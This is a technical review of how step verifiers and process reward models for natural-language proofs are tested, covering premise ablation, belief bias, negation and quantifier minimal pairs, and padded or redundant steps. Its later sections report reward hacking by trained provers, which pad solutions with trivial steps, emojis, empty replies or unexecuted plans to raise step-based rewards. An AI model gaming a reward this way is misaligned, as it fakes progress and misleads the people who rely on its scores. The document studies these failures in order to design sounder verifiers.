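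Their RoBERTa classifier gave the correct new label for 76% of the edited pairs that had been entailments, so it accepted at most 24% of them. When an edit made a neutral conclusion follow, it recognized this only 42% of the time. A simpler model that looked only at words and short phrases got 16% of all the edited pairs right. RoBERTa clearly used the premises. But each figure comes from only 50 to 100 edited pairs, and a false-acceptance rate near 24% would still leave many invalid steps that a prover could exploit.

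### Missing facts in multi-hop fact checking

The closest published match to the audit comes from fact checking. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and the related model ALBERT to judge claims from evidence. They then removed sentences or phrases from the evidence for claims that all three models had judged correctly. Annotators decided whether the remaining evidence was sufficient and, if so, whether the removed part was irrelevant or repeated elsewhere.

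The models did worst on HoVer, whose claims depend on two to four sentences from different Wikipedia articles. In a sample of 200 cases where all three models still found the evidence sufficient after a sentence was removed, annotators judged it insufficient in 156. The removed sentence was irrelevant in another 32 cases and repeated in 12, so it was unnecessary in only about a fifth of the sample. When all three models changed their verdict to insufficient, they were right in 195 of 200 cases.

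These figures show that a verdict on claims of this kind is unreliable even if it stays the same after a sentence is removed. They do not give a false-acceptance rate, because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases in which the models kept the verdict, changed it or disagreed. Across the datasets, the models detected 63% of missing necessary dates but only 21% of missing necessary adverbs and similar modifiers. A verifier with the same weakness might accept a conclusion about all patients from a premise about patients who "usually" recover.

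Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. Each model judged a claim and cited the sentences it had used. A program then deleted those sentences and had the model judge the claim again, up to four times. The table shows results for FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles. The second column is calculated from the measures they report.

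| Verifier | Correct verdict, full evidence | Same correct verdict after the first deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 83% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned with and without evidence | 96% | 1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate but much less sensitive to the evidence. Even after four rounds of deletions, it kept 89% of its original accuracy. But Deng and colleagues left out claims whose correct label was "not enough information", so the model never saw an example of that answer during ordinary fine-tuning. The result therefore reflects that choice of training data more than fine-tuning in general. Some of the verdicts may also have been justified, because an article can contain further evidence that the model did not cite at first.

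The last model in the table was also trained on copies of the examples with the evidence removed and "not enough information" as the answer. This solved the problem on FEVER, but on a set of climate claims the model scored 75% with full evidence, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning. Elazar and colleagues added examples with swapped premises to the training data, which raised one classifier's rate of changed answers on MNLI from 72% to nearly 100% with no loss of accuracy. After such training, the same kind of edit is a weak test, because the model may have learned to recognize it. The developer should therefore keep at least one kind of edit for testing only.

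A verifier can also respond to every premise without connecting them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) tests for this by giving a model parts of the text, none of which contains all the necessary facts, and combining its outputs. The paper attributes a substantial amount of the progress on one multi-hop benchmark to models getting better at answering this way. The equivalent test for a step verifier is to score the step with each premise alone and check whether a simple combination of those scores predicts the score with all the premises.

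### When the model already holds the conclusion true

Here, a model "believes" a sentence if it calls the sentence true when asked about it without any premises. Large language models do this often. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 reached a verdict on about half of the claims in a fact-checking test without seeing any evidence. This is harmless in itself, but believing a step's conclusion can lead a verifier to accept the step even when the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

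*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* measures the effect by replacing premises with random ones. In one example, the conclusion that George Bush is a politician from Texas originally follows from the premise that he was the governor of Texas. The replacement premise is only that he resided in Texas. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to accept an inference from a random premise when they judged the conclusion true as when they did not. About 10% of the random premises did entail the conclusion by accident. Instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

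Replacing the names confirmed that memory was involved. The inference from "India exports tons of rice" to "India exports rice" is just as valid for any other exporter and product. But when the researchers substituted other well-known names, the share of valid inferences that GPT-3.5 accepted fell from 92% to 55%. With rare names it fell to 67%, so an audit should use rare or invented names. Another bias remained even with placeholders such as "location X", as the models accepted random premises 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the premise's wording was rarer than the conclusion's. Specific terms are usually rarer than general ones, so a premise with rarer wording than its conclusion is a rough sign of entailment.

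These models are from 2023 or earlier. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested newer ones on syllogisms, arguments with two premises about categories. In one invalid example, the premises are that no dogs are cats and no canines are cats, and the conclusion is that some dogs are canines. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. The table shows two models' error rates when they answered directly and when they wrote out their reasoning.

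| Model | Invalid, true conclusion: accepted | Invalid, false conclusion: accepted | Valid, false conclusion: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 32.5% | 2.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | 13.4% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, direct answer | 9.2% | 2.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, written reasoning | 0.9% | 0.1% | 7.5% |

When Qwen2.5 answered directly, it accepted invalid arguments about 16 times as often if the conclusion was true. Written reasoning reduced this effect in both models and almost eliminated these false acceptances in Qwen3. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) also found a belief effect in most of the models it tested.

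Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the effect to the models' internal activations. They computed the average difference between a model's activations for statements it called true and statements it called false. Adding this difference to the activations while the model judged an argument could change its answer from invalid to valid. The model's representations of truth and validity therefore overlap, and one can directly influence the other.

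A small classifier gives its score immediately, so it can't reduce the effect of belief by writing out its reasoning. It also has less stored knowledge, and nobody seems to have measured how strongly belief affects a trained step verifier. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) proposes judging an inference on several alternative examples instead of only the original, which doesn't require written reasoning. It reports better overall performance and less influence from the model's beliefs. The method requires several scores for every step.

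If the target claim is true, a prover can exploit the effect by stating facts on the right topic and then asserting the claim.

### Step verifiers

No published study appears to have run the full audit on a verifier trained for proof steps. Yang and colleagues removed the verifier's scores from the search but did not test steps with missing premises. *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* (2022) withholds premises from proofs, but it tests whether a model can supply them, not whether it rejects the incomplete step. The audit would need little computation, since 1,000 two-premise steps require only 8,000 scores. Most of the work would be labelling which premises are necessary and checking the edited premises.

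*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test of reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems, including some that score each step. The problem statement is the main premise in this setting, and removing it changed the scores less than removing parts of the solution did. In one experiment, a small reward model was used to choose the best of 16 solutions. The chosen answers were correct 66.5% of the time on average when the model was given the problem and 66.1% when it was not, compared with 64.4% with no selection.

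The reward model evidently did compare the solution with the problem when both were present. Its scores changed much more when the researchers changed the numbers in the problem than when they removed the problem, especially on grade-school questions. Solutions usually repeat the important numbers, so the problem statement was probably redundant in many cases. An audit that only removed premises would have missed this, because the model would have looked as if it ignored the problem.

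Sound checking requires sensitivity to the premises, as Srikanth and Rudinger argue, but sensitivity isn't enough. A verifier that only checks for a chain of shared terms between the premises and the conclusion would pass the audit. It would accept the belt-buckle step because "metal" connects the buckle to magnetism, and reject every edited version in the first table because each edit breaks the chain. But it would also accept the earlier invalid step about the virus and the toxin, because "bacterium" connects the two. A prover trained against this verifier could keep all its premises relevant and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

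## Testing negation, quantifiers and the direction of inference

A verifier can match the shared terms in a step but miss a change in a small logical word. "All the metals in the tray are magnetic" and "None of the metals in the tray are magnetic" have almost the same words but support opposite conclusions. Researchers test verifiers on such words with minimal pairs, two nearly identical inferences of which only one is valid.

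### More general or more specific

"Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", so a writer can replace the noun after "some" with a more general one. "No dogs bark" entails "No poodles bark" but not "No animals bark", so the noun after "no" can be made more specific but not more general. This property is called monotonicity. A position in a sentence is upward monotone if putting a more general phrase there always keeps a true sentence true, and downward monotone if putting a more specific one there does.

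| Word | Phrase that changes | Safe change | Valid step |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | noun | more general | Some poodles bark, so some dogs bark. |
| all | noun | more specific | All dogs bark, so all poodles bark. |
| no | noun | more specific | No dogs bark, so no poodles bark. |
| few | predicate | more specific | Few dogs bark, so few dogs bark loudly. |
| not | negated phrase | more specific | Rex is not a dog, so Rex is not a poodle. |
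| if | condition | more specific | If a dog barks, the baby wakes, so if a poodle barks, the baby wakes. |

Swapping the premise and the conclusion makes every step in the table invalid.

A quantifier such as "all" has two positions, the noun and the predicate, and they can differ. The predicate of "all" is upward monotone, since "All dogs bark loudly" entails "All dogs bark". Let $Q(A,B)$ stand for a sentence such as "few dogs bark", where $A$ is the set of dogs and $B$ the set of things that bark. The definition in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) makes $Q$ downward monotone if

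$$Q(A,B) \text{ and } B' \subseteq B \;\text{ always imply }\; Q(A,B').$$

Two reversals of the direction of inference cancel out. "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner", because "all" reverses the direction for its noun and "not" reverses it back. A reader therefore has to work out which logical words apply to a phrase (their scope) as well as which ones the sentence contains.

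A classifier trained on SNLI or MNLI is trained on few examples of downward inference. Crowd workers usually wrote an entailed conclusion by making the premise vaguer, which is an upward inference. After "no" or "not", a valid conclusion may instead add detail, but in SNLI added detail is a sign of the neutral label.

### Scores in each direction

*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) introduced MED, a test of 5,382 sentence pairs. For most pairs, crowd workers made a marked part of a sentence more specific, and the rules of monotonicity determined the label. The researchers kept a pair only if three other workers all agreed with that label, which happened for 22% of the pairs. The remaining pairs came from linguistics publications and older test sets.

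*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced a more tightly controlled test called MoNLI. Each of its 2,678 pairs changes one noun in an SNLI sentence, and in 1,202 pairs that noun is in the scope of "not". For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". Each pair of sentences appears in both orders, once as an entailment and once as neutral. Every replacement noun also occurs in the SNLI training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a failure.

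The table gives BERT's accuracy.

| Test | Training data | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MED | MNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% |
| MED | MNLI and HELP | 76.0% | 70.3% |
| MoNLI | SNLI | 94.4% | 2.2% |
| MoNLI | SNLI and negated MoNLI pairs | not reported | 90.0% |

An accuracy of 2.2% is far worse than guessing. BERT's answers matched the relation between the nouns, as if "not" were absent. Half of the negated pairs are invalid, so it must have accepted more than 95% of those. Adding MNLI to the training data hardly changed the result, although about 18,000 MNLI pairs have a negation in both sentences. Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in the MNLI training set.

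Researchers found that BERT confused "few" with "a few". Of the 394 MED problems that every model got wrong, 148 were downward inferences with "few". When they changed "few" to "a few" or deleted it, BERT gave the same answers.

### What extra training repaired

HELP, the additional training set in the table, contains about 36,000 pairs. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) generated it by finding logical words in parsed sentences, working out the direction of inference at each position, and replacing a word or dropping a phrase. They judged 146 of 500 sampled pairs unnatural, but training on the data raised BERT's accuracy on MED's downward inferences by 47 points.

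Results for particular constructions suggest that BERT had not learned the general rule. Its accuracy on sentences with two reversals fell from 74% to 29%. On downward inferences with conditionals, it rose only from 16% to 20%, which is a serious weakness in a step verifier because proofs rely heavily on "if". Training BERT on examples of only one direction made it better at that direction and worse at the other.

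Some errors persisted despite plenty of relevant training data. On two other test sets, all the models wrongly accepted inferences such as "He is either in London or in Paris, so he is in London". HELP has 21,000 examples in which either a valid conclusion is longer than its premise or an invalid conclusion uses only words from the premise.

Fine-tuning on MoNLI looked more successful. Geiger and colleagues used different nouns in the training and test pairs, so the 90% accuracy shows that BERT could apply the reversal to new nouns. BERT's accuracy on SNLI barely changed. But every negated example had a single "not" that affected the changed noun.

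In *ScoNe*, She, Bowman and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of training carries over to other arrangements of negation. They expanded each negated MoNLI example into six versions with up to two negations, some of which don't affect the noun. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the negation doesn't affect "horse". In "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", both negations affect it and cancel out. The table shows the accuracy of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, after different kinds of training, all of which started with MNLI and two other NLI datasets.

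| Added training data | No negation | One, outside its scope | One, in its scope | Two, both in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 86.0% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| MoNLI | 96.2% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 8.9% |
| MED | 84.8% | 83.5% | 99.5% | 58.9% |
| MoNLI and ScoNe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

After training on MoNLI, DeBERTa could tell whether the noun that changes was in the scope of a negation, meaning that the negation applied to it, so the model had learned more than to look for "not". But it treated two negations that applied to the noun like one. Training on ScoNe fixed that, although these results don't show how the model would handle three negations or a negated quantifier.

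Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, tested negation more broadly by adding "not" to the main verb of the premise, the conclusion or both in 1,500 pairs from SNLI, MNLI and RTE. People then labeled the resulting 4,500 pairs. RoBERTa trained on MNLI scored 87.9% on the original MNLI pairs and 66.7% on the negated ones. Adding 70% of the negated pairs to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the rest by 23 points for SNLI but only 3 for MNLI, whose sentences are longer and more varied. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) tested a RoBERTa model trained on the same kind of pairs and found it had the most trouble with negation next to a quantifier.

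Fine-tuned models therefore generalized to new words in familiar constructions, but often not to new combinations of logical words. None of these studies tested a verifier trained on proof steps. The invalid steps used to train NLProofS would probably not help much, because none of the three edits Yang and colleagues used to create them changes a "not", an "all" or an "if" within a premise.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

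Recent large models do far better on formal problems. In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested models on 24 forms of syllogism. All 24 are valid in traditional logic, but only 15 are valid in modern logic, where "All unicorns are hairy" doesn't imply that any unicorns exist. GPT-5, released in August 2025, followed modern logic in every case, and OpenAI's earlier model o3 did so in at least 99.5% of cases. But the test includes no forms that are invalid in both systems, so it doesn't show whether a model would catch an ordinary fallacy.

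*An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) asked GPT-5 whether the statements in each of the 256 classic forms could be true together. With ordinary words, GPT-5 got all but one right, though 16 of its correct answers came with a wrong explanation. It got all of them right only when long random symbols replaced the words.

*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could follow a stated rule for interpreting "not". For instance, if a register doesn't list a drug as approved, one rule treats the drug as not approved and another leaves the question open. Two frontier models scored 100% on the main test. The best open model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the rule, and every open model changed some answers when the researchers reordered the premises.

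Language models still make errors on negation in ordinary questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the first answer was correct, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated question 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. The negated questions are odd, and answering them is a different task from judging a proof step, so the error rates don't transfer directly.

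Models may fail on negation even when they can process it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found components in open models that processed negation correctly, but attention in later layers then favored simple shortcuts. Disabling that attention greatly improved accuracy.

The most relevant result for a small verifier comes from a competition on judging syllogisms. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) took DeBERTa classifiers already trained on NLI and fine-tuned them on generated syllogisms. The classifiers reached 100% accuracy in English, even with ordinary training, and about 89% on a harder version with twelve languages and irrelevant premises. Small classifiers can evidently learn the rules of syllogisms. But the generator covered all 256 forms, so the perfect score doesn't show that a classifier could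 judge a form it had never seen, or the looser sentences of a real proof.

### Four errors in proof steps

The table pairs each of four common errors with a valid step. Both steps in a pair have the same conclusion, so a classifier can't tell which one is valid from the conclusion alone.

| Error | Invalid step | Valid counterpart | Possible misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing "all" (illicit conversion) | All the infected plants are in greenhouse 2. This plant is in greenhouse 2. So this plant is infected. | All the plants in greenhouse 2 are infected. This plant is in greenhouse 2. So this plant is infected. | The two steps contain exactly the same words. |
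| Dropping "not" | Valves with a red tag are not safe to open. Valve 7 has a red tag. So valve 7 is safe to open. | Valves with a red tag are safe to open. Valve 7 has a red tag. So valve 7 is safe to open. | The conclusion copies the premises' words and has no negation. |
| Chaining "most" as if it were "all" | Most of the nurses are union members. Most union members voted to strike. So most of the nurses voted to strike. | Most of the nurses are union members. All union members voted to strike. So most of the nurses voted to strike. | "Union members" links the premises, and "most" appears in the conclusion. |
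| Denying the antecedent | If the alarm is on, the door is locked. The alarm is not on. So the door is not locked. | If the door is locked, the alarm is on. The alarm is not on. So the door is not locked. | "Not" appears in both a premise and the conclusion. |

Illicit conversion still misled some fairly recent models. In *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?*, Ando and Mineshima (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 53% of the problems that invite this error and 70% of the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 84% on both. The percentages imply that only 19 problems invited this error, so the comparison is rough. Both models did much worse when no conclusion followed from the premises than when one did (63% against 98% for Claude).

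The MoNLI results show that a classifier can miss a dropped "not" almost every time, even though this is the simplest of the four errors to describe. *Not another Negation Benchmark* also found that models predicted entailment more often when the conclusion contained no negation.

Chaining "most" is harder to label, because NLI counts a conclusion as entailed if it is very probably true. If 95% of the nurses are members and 95% of members voted to strike, then most of the nurses probably voted to strike. But "most" can also mean 60%. If both figures are 60%, and the nurses who are members voted like the other members, only 36% of the nurses voted to strike (assuming that only members could vote). The premises fit both cases, so the step should fail, but a verifier trained on ordinary NLI labels may pass it. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related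 confusion in large models, which often failed to separate what a general statement supports by default from what strictly follows.

Denying the antecedent can seem reasonable because people often read "if" as "only if". *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that listeners tend to assume the speaker has named every condition that matters. Someone who hears "If you finish the report, you can go home" will probably conclude that they can't leave until they finish it. But in the door example, someone could have locked the door for another reason.

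Models both accept and produce arguments that deny the antecedent. In an example from *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the premises are that anyone who wants to drive a car must have a license and that you don't want to drive. Llama 3.3 accepted the conclusion that you are not required to have a license, while GPT-4o rejected it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found a proof in which Grok-4 denied the antecedent by misapplying modus tollens to "B implies A" and "not B".

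The matching "not" in such steps may also raise the score. Hossain and colleagues examined 100 MNLI pairs with negation. When a negated phrase had a counterpart in the other sentence, that counterpart was also negated in two-thirds of the entailments but in fewer than 3% of the contradictions.

### Building a test from the prover's steps

Public tests use captions, short stories and textbook syllogisms. A developer who wants to know how a verifier will treat a particular prover can build minimal pairs from that prover's own steps:

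1. Collect valid steps that contain "all", "no", "some", "most", "few", "not" or "if". Include steps the verifier rejected, so that the sample doesn't favor its existing habits.
2. Make one change to the premises of each step so that the conclusion no longer follows. Reverse an "all" or "if" sentence, add or remove "not", change "all" to "most", or replace a noun with a more general or more specific one. Keep the conclusion the same.
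3. Repair some of the prover's invalid steps in the same way, so that the edited step is not always the invalid one.
4. Balance negative and affirmative conclusions. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) has a suitable design, with 2,680 items for each combination of valid or invalid and affirmative or negated. Since each pair shares one conclusion, the developer only has to choose equal numbers of pairs with each kind.
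5. Have people check every label. For an invalid step, they should describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.
6. Add copies with invented names, so that belief in the conclusion can't decide the score, and copies with different forms of negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy changed dramatically when the same negation appeared as a prefix instead of "not".

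Software can suggest the edits, but it shouldn't be relied on to settle the labels. The automatic tagger in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) agreed with MED about the direction of inference for only 88.3% of items. Words whose direction of inference is unclear are best left out. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) notes that linguists still disagree about the monotonicity of "only" and "many". The noun after "few" is also doubtful, because "few" can mean a small proportion, and a small proportion of dogs might bark even if every poodle does. The developer also has to decide in advance whether "all" implies "some" and whether a missing record counts as a "no".

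A pair counts as correct only if the verifier passes the valid step and fails the invalid one. With scores $v_i^{+}$ and $v_i^{-}$ for the valid and invalid steps of pair $i$, and a threshold $t$, the accuracy over $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[v_i^{+} > t]\;\mathbf{1}[v_i^{-} \le t],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A verifier that ignores the changed word gives both steps nearly the same score, so it gets about 50% of the single steps right but almost none of the pairs. Random guessing gets 25% of the pairs. A verifier that passes 95% of the valid steps and rejects 55% of the invalid ones has an ordinary accuracy of 75%, but it can get at most 55% of the pairs right.

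The developer should report this figure separately for each logical word and each direction, since good results on upward inferences can hide bad results on downward ones. With about 100 pairs per category, the standard error is at most 5 points. If the developer will later train on some of the pairs, the test pairs need different sentence patterns as well as different nouns. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) split HELP so that no sentence context appeared in both training and testing.

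If the score will serve as a reward, the average gap $v_i^{+} - v_i^{-}$ also matters, as it does with premise ablation. A threshold of 0.9 accepts a valid step that scores 0.91 and rejects an invalid one that scores 0.88, but a prover rewarded with the score itself would lose only 0.03 for reversing the "all" statement.

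## Catching trivial, redundant and over-small steps

A verifier that passed every test of negation, quantifiers and missing premises would still accept steps that don't advance a proof. In strict logic, every sentence entails itself, so a step that copies a premise as its conclusion is valid. A valid step also stays valid when premises are added, because they can only narrow the situations in which all the premises are true. (Under the looser standard of NLI, an added premise can sometimes undo an entailment, as with the library that closes for repairs.) A prover can therefore write any number of steps that don't advance the proof, and even a perfect judge of strict entailment would accept them.

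### Valid steps that add nothing

The table shows four kinds of padding, using the belt-buckle proof.

| Kind of padding | Example |
|---|---|
| Copying a premise | Metal is sometimes magnetic, so metal is sometimes magnetic. |
| Adding an unneeded premise | A belt buckle is made of metal, metal is sometimes magnetic, and belts hold up trousers. So a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic. |
| Restating an earlier step | A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic, so belt buckles can be magnetic. |
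| Splitting one inference into many | A belt buckle is made of metal, so its material is metal. Its material is metal, and metal is sometimes magnetic, so its material is sometimes magnetic. Its material is sometimes magnetic, so the buckle is sometimes magnetic. |

A program can find exact copies by comparing strings. Restatements are harder because the wording changes and the original may be many steps back, outside the input of a verifier that scores one step at a time. When an inference is split into over-small steps, no individual step is wrong. Yang and colleagues trained the NLProofS verifier to reject copied premises, which are only the simplest of these cases.

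Small steps are often useful because a step that applies one rule to one fact leaves little room for a hidden assumption. If the step fails, the reader knows exactly where the argument went wrong. Going straight from "a belt buckle is made of metal" to "a magnet will stick to it" assumes that the metal is magnetic, which not all metals are, and an extra step would make that assumption explicit. The three-step version in the table, however, only rewords the premises.

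Steps can also be too small to check well. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) used an NLI classifier to score the correctness of reasoning chains, and compared three definitions of a step. It measured how closely the scores tracked errors inserted into EntailmentBank proofs, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that every flawed chain scored below every sound one. For one type of error, called a swap, the result was 0.38 when each step was a sentence, 0.28 when it was a clause, and 0.13 when it was the whole chain.

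### Irrelevant and redundant premises

The best data on unneeded premises comes from RDTE, the collection of arguments by ChatGPT and GPT-4 that Weir and colleagues annotated. They define the two faults by what happens when a premise is removed:

- A premise is irrelevant if removing it, considered in isolation, makes no difference to how well the conclusion is supported.
- A premise is redundant if removing it makes no difference while the other premises are still there.

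In the belt-buckle step, "belts hold up trousers" is irrelevant. "A belt buckle is a metal object" is relevant, but redundant alongside "a belt buckle is made of metal".

Of the arguments in RDTE, 49% had at least one irrelevant premise and 36% had at least one redundant one. But by definition an irrelevant premise is also redundant, as Weir and colleagues point out, so at least 49% should have had a redundant premise. The mismatch probably arose because the annotators' rubric defined redundancy more narrowly, by whether a premise adds information that the other premises lack. In the Grand Canyon argument, the premise that the canyon is a landscape got 3 out of 5 for relevance, low enough to count as irrelevant, but 5 for redundancy, the best score. A classifier trained on the redundancy ratings would therefore learn to detect repetition and miss many other unneeded premises.

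The 49% also includes premises that help slightly, since the rubric gives a relevance score of 3 when removing the premise would make little difference.

Under the rubric, an argument with a premise that essentially restates the conclusion can score at most 2 for sufficiency, so it fails, but an argument with an unnecessary third premise can still get a passing score of 4. Weir and colleagues wanted to detect redundancy because their program searches for a proof of every premise, and proving the same information twice wastes part of its limited search. A prover rewarded for each step has an incentive to add redundant steps.

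### How the proof score changes the incentive

Whether padding raises a proof's overall score depends on how the developer combines the step scores. Suppose a proof has three steps that score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40. The prover can add five copied steps that score 0.99 each, or split the weak step into two that score 0.80 each.

| Proof | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
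| With five copied steps | 7.25 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| With the weak step split in two | 3.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Copying greatly increases the sum and raises the mean above 0.9, even though the weak step is still there. Copying doesn't change the minimum, and it slightly lowers the product.

Splitting raises all four scores without making the argument better. For example, the weak step might go from "the buckle is made of metal" to "a magnet will stick to it". The prover could split it in two by adding "the buckle is probably magnetic" in between. The gap in the argument is the same size, but each step now contains only part of it.

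With consistent probabilities, splitting an inference would not raise the proof's product. If the original inference has a 0.40 chance of being valid, the chances for its two parts should multiply to 0.40, so each is about 0.63 if they are equal. The proof's product stays at 0.36, but its minimum rises from 0.40 to 0.63. The minimum rule used in NLProofS therefore encourages splitting even if the verifier's scores are accurate.

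Every extra step that scores below 1 lowers the product of the step scores, so the prover can raise it by leaving out useful steps. For example, dropping one step that scored 0.95 raises the product from 0.36 to 0.38 if the other scores stay the same.

None of these rules detects an unneeded premise, because a step that contains one can still get a high score. Entailer is a partial exception, since it also multiplies the proof's score by the truth score of each premise. An unneeded premise with a truth score of 0.9 therefore lowers the proof's score by a tenth.

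### What provers did in training

Most evidence on how provers respond to scoring comes from process reward models, which score the steps of mathematical solutions. Unlike NLI classifiers, these models usually see the problem and all the earlier steps, and they learn from labels for mathematical correctness. The experiments therefore show how different scoring rules affect a prover, but not how often an entailment classifier would accept a particular kind of padding.

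Adding up the step scores had the worst results. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, rewarded a small model for correct answers and for the total of its step scores. The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. In one solution, the reward model gave 0.98 to "Understand pattern" and 0.93 to "Solve". Later steps were single words or emojis, and even "nothing" earned 0.13. The total reward was 146. Since every score was positive, the model could always earn more by adding steps.

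*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with two kinds of process reward model. The rewards rose quickly while the answers became longer and less accurate, and a measure of repeated phrases nearly reached its maximum.

Rewarding a model for the average score of its steps encourages it to split them into smaller ones. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried a reward that was 60% a verdict on the whole solution and 40% the share of steps judged correct. The average number of steps rose steadily, and this reward produced the least accurate model of the four designs they compared. In one example, the model correctly solved the same problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later, when the conversion of numbers to base 10 had grown from two steps to nine.

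The longer solution also contains a mistake. One step introduces a list of the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, and the next includes 14 in the list. The model removes 14 two steps later. Even if the verifier caught this mistake, 38 of the 39 steps would count as correct, for a step average of 97%, compared with 95% for one mistake in 19 steps.

That difference adds only about 0.01 to the reward, but it can have a large effect in training. The algorithm compares 16 solutions to each problem and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. When all 16 get the same overall verdict, the step average alone determines which solutions become more likely.

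Giving a step credit based on the lowest of the later scores works better than using their sum, but it does not prevent reward hacking. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Stop Summation* and call the one based on the minimum PURE. When credit was based on the sum, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the model's average on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The model had learned to write plans, which scored well, without carrying them out. For one trigonometry problem, it listed seven things to do and never calculated anything.

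With the minimum step score as the reward, the model reached 49.3%, about the same as one trained on final answers (48.3%). But at update 270 it too began to earn higher rewards for worse answers, such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response. The reward model scored each step before it was clear whether more would follow, and it did not penalize these responses. With almost no steps to score, the minimum easily stayed high. A proof verifier can block this trick by requiring the last conclusion to match the target claim.

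PURE's minimum is also only approximate. To fit the method into standard training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score $r_i$ by a weight and add up the results. The weights are

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}, \qquad T = 0.1,$$

so low scores count far more than high ones. For the three-step proof above, the result is 0.404, very close to the true minimum of 0.40. Five copied steps raise it to 0.41, and a hundred raise it to 0.53. An approximate minimum therefore still rewards padding if the prover writes enough of it.

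Some scoring rules push provers to write fewer steps. Rahman and colleagues tested a reward in which each correct step earned one divided by the number of steps, and the model began putting its whole solution into a single step. Cheng and colleagues got a similar result when they compared each solution with the average reward per step in other solutions. Their program split the text at blank lines, so the model stopped writing blank lines. In both cases the verifier had one long step to judge and could no longer check the reasoning step by step.

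Rewarding length does not always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a model a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning. The model wrote about six on average, and its correct answers had more lines than its incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5) and a higher share of lines with arithmetic. But the bonus was the same for three lines as for thirty, so padding beyond the third line did not increase the reward.

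### Detecting repetition

The most direct remedy is to check for repeated content. The proof search that Weir and colleagues built converts each new statement into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with earlier ones. If the similarity is at least 0.9, the program treats the statements as the same and reuses the earlier proof. This catches restatements that string comparison would miss. It could also merge statements that differ in one important word, such as "safe to open" and "not safe to open", so a developer should test it on such pairs first.

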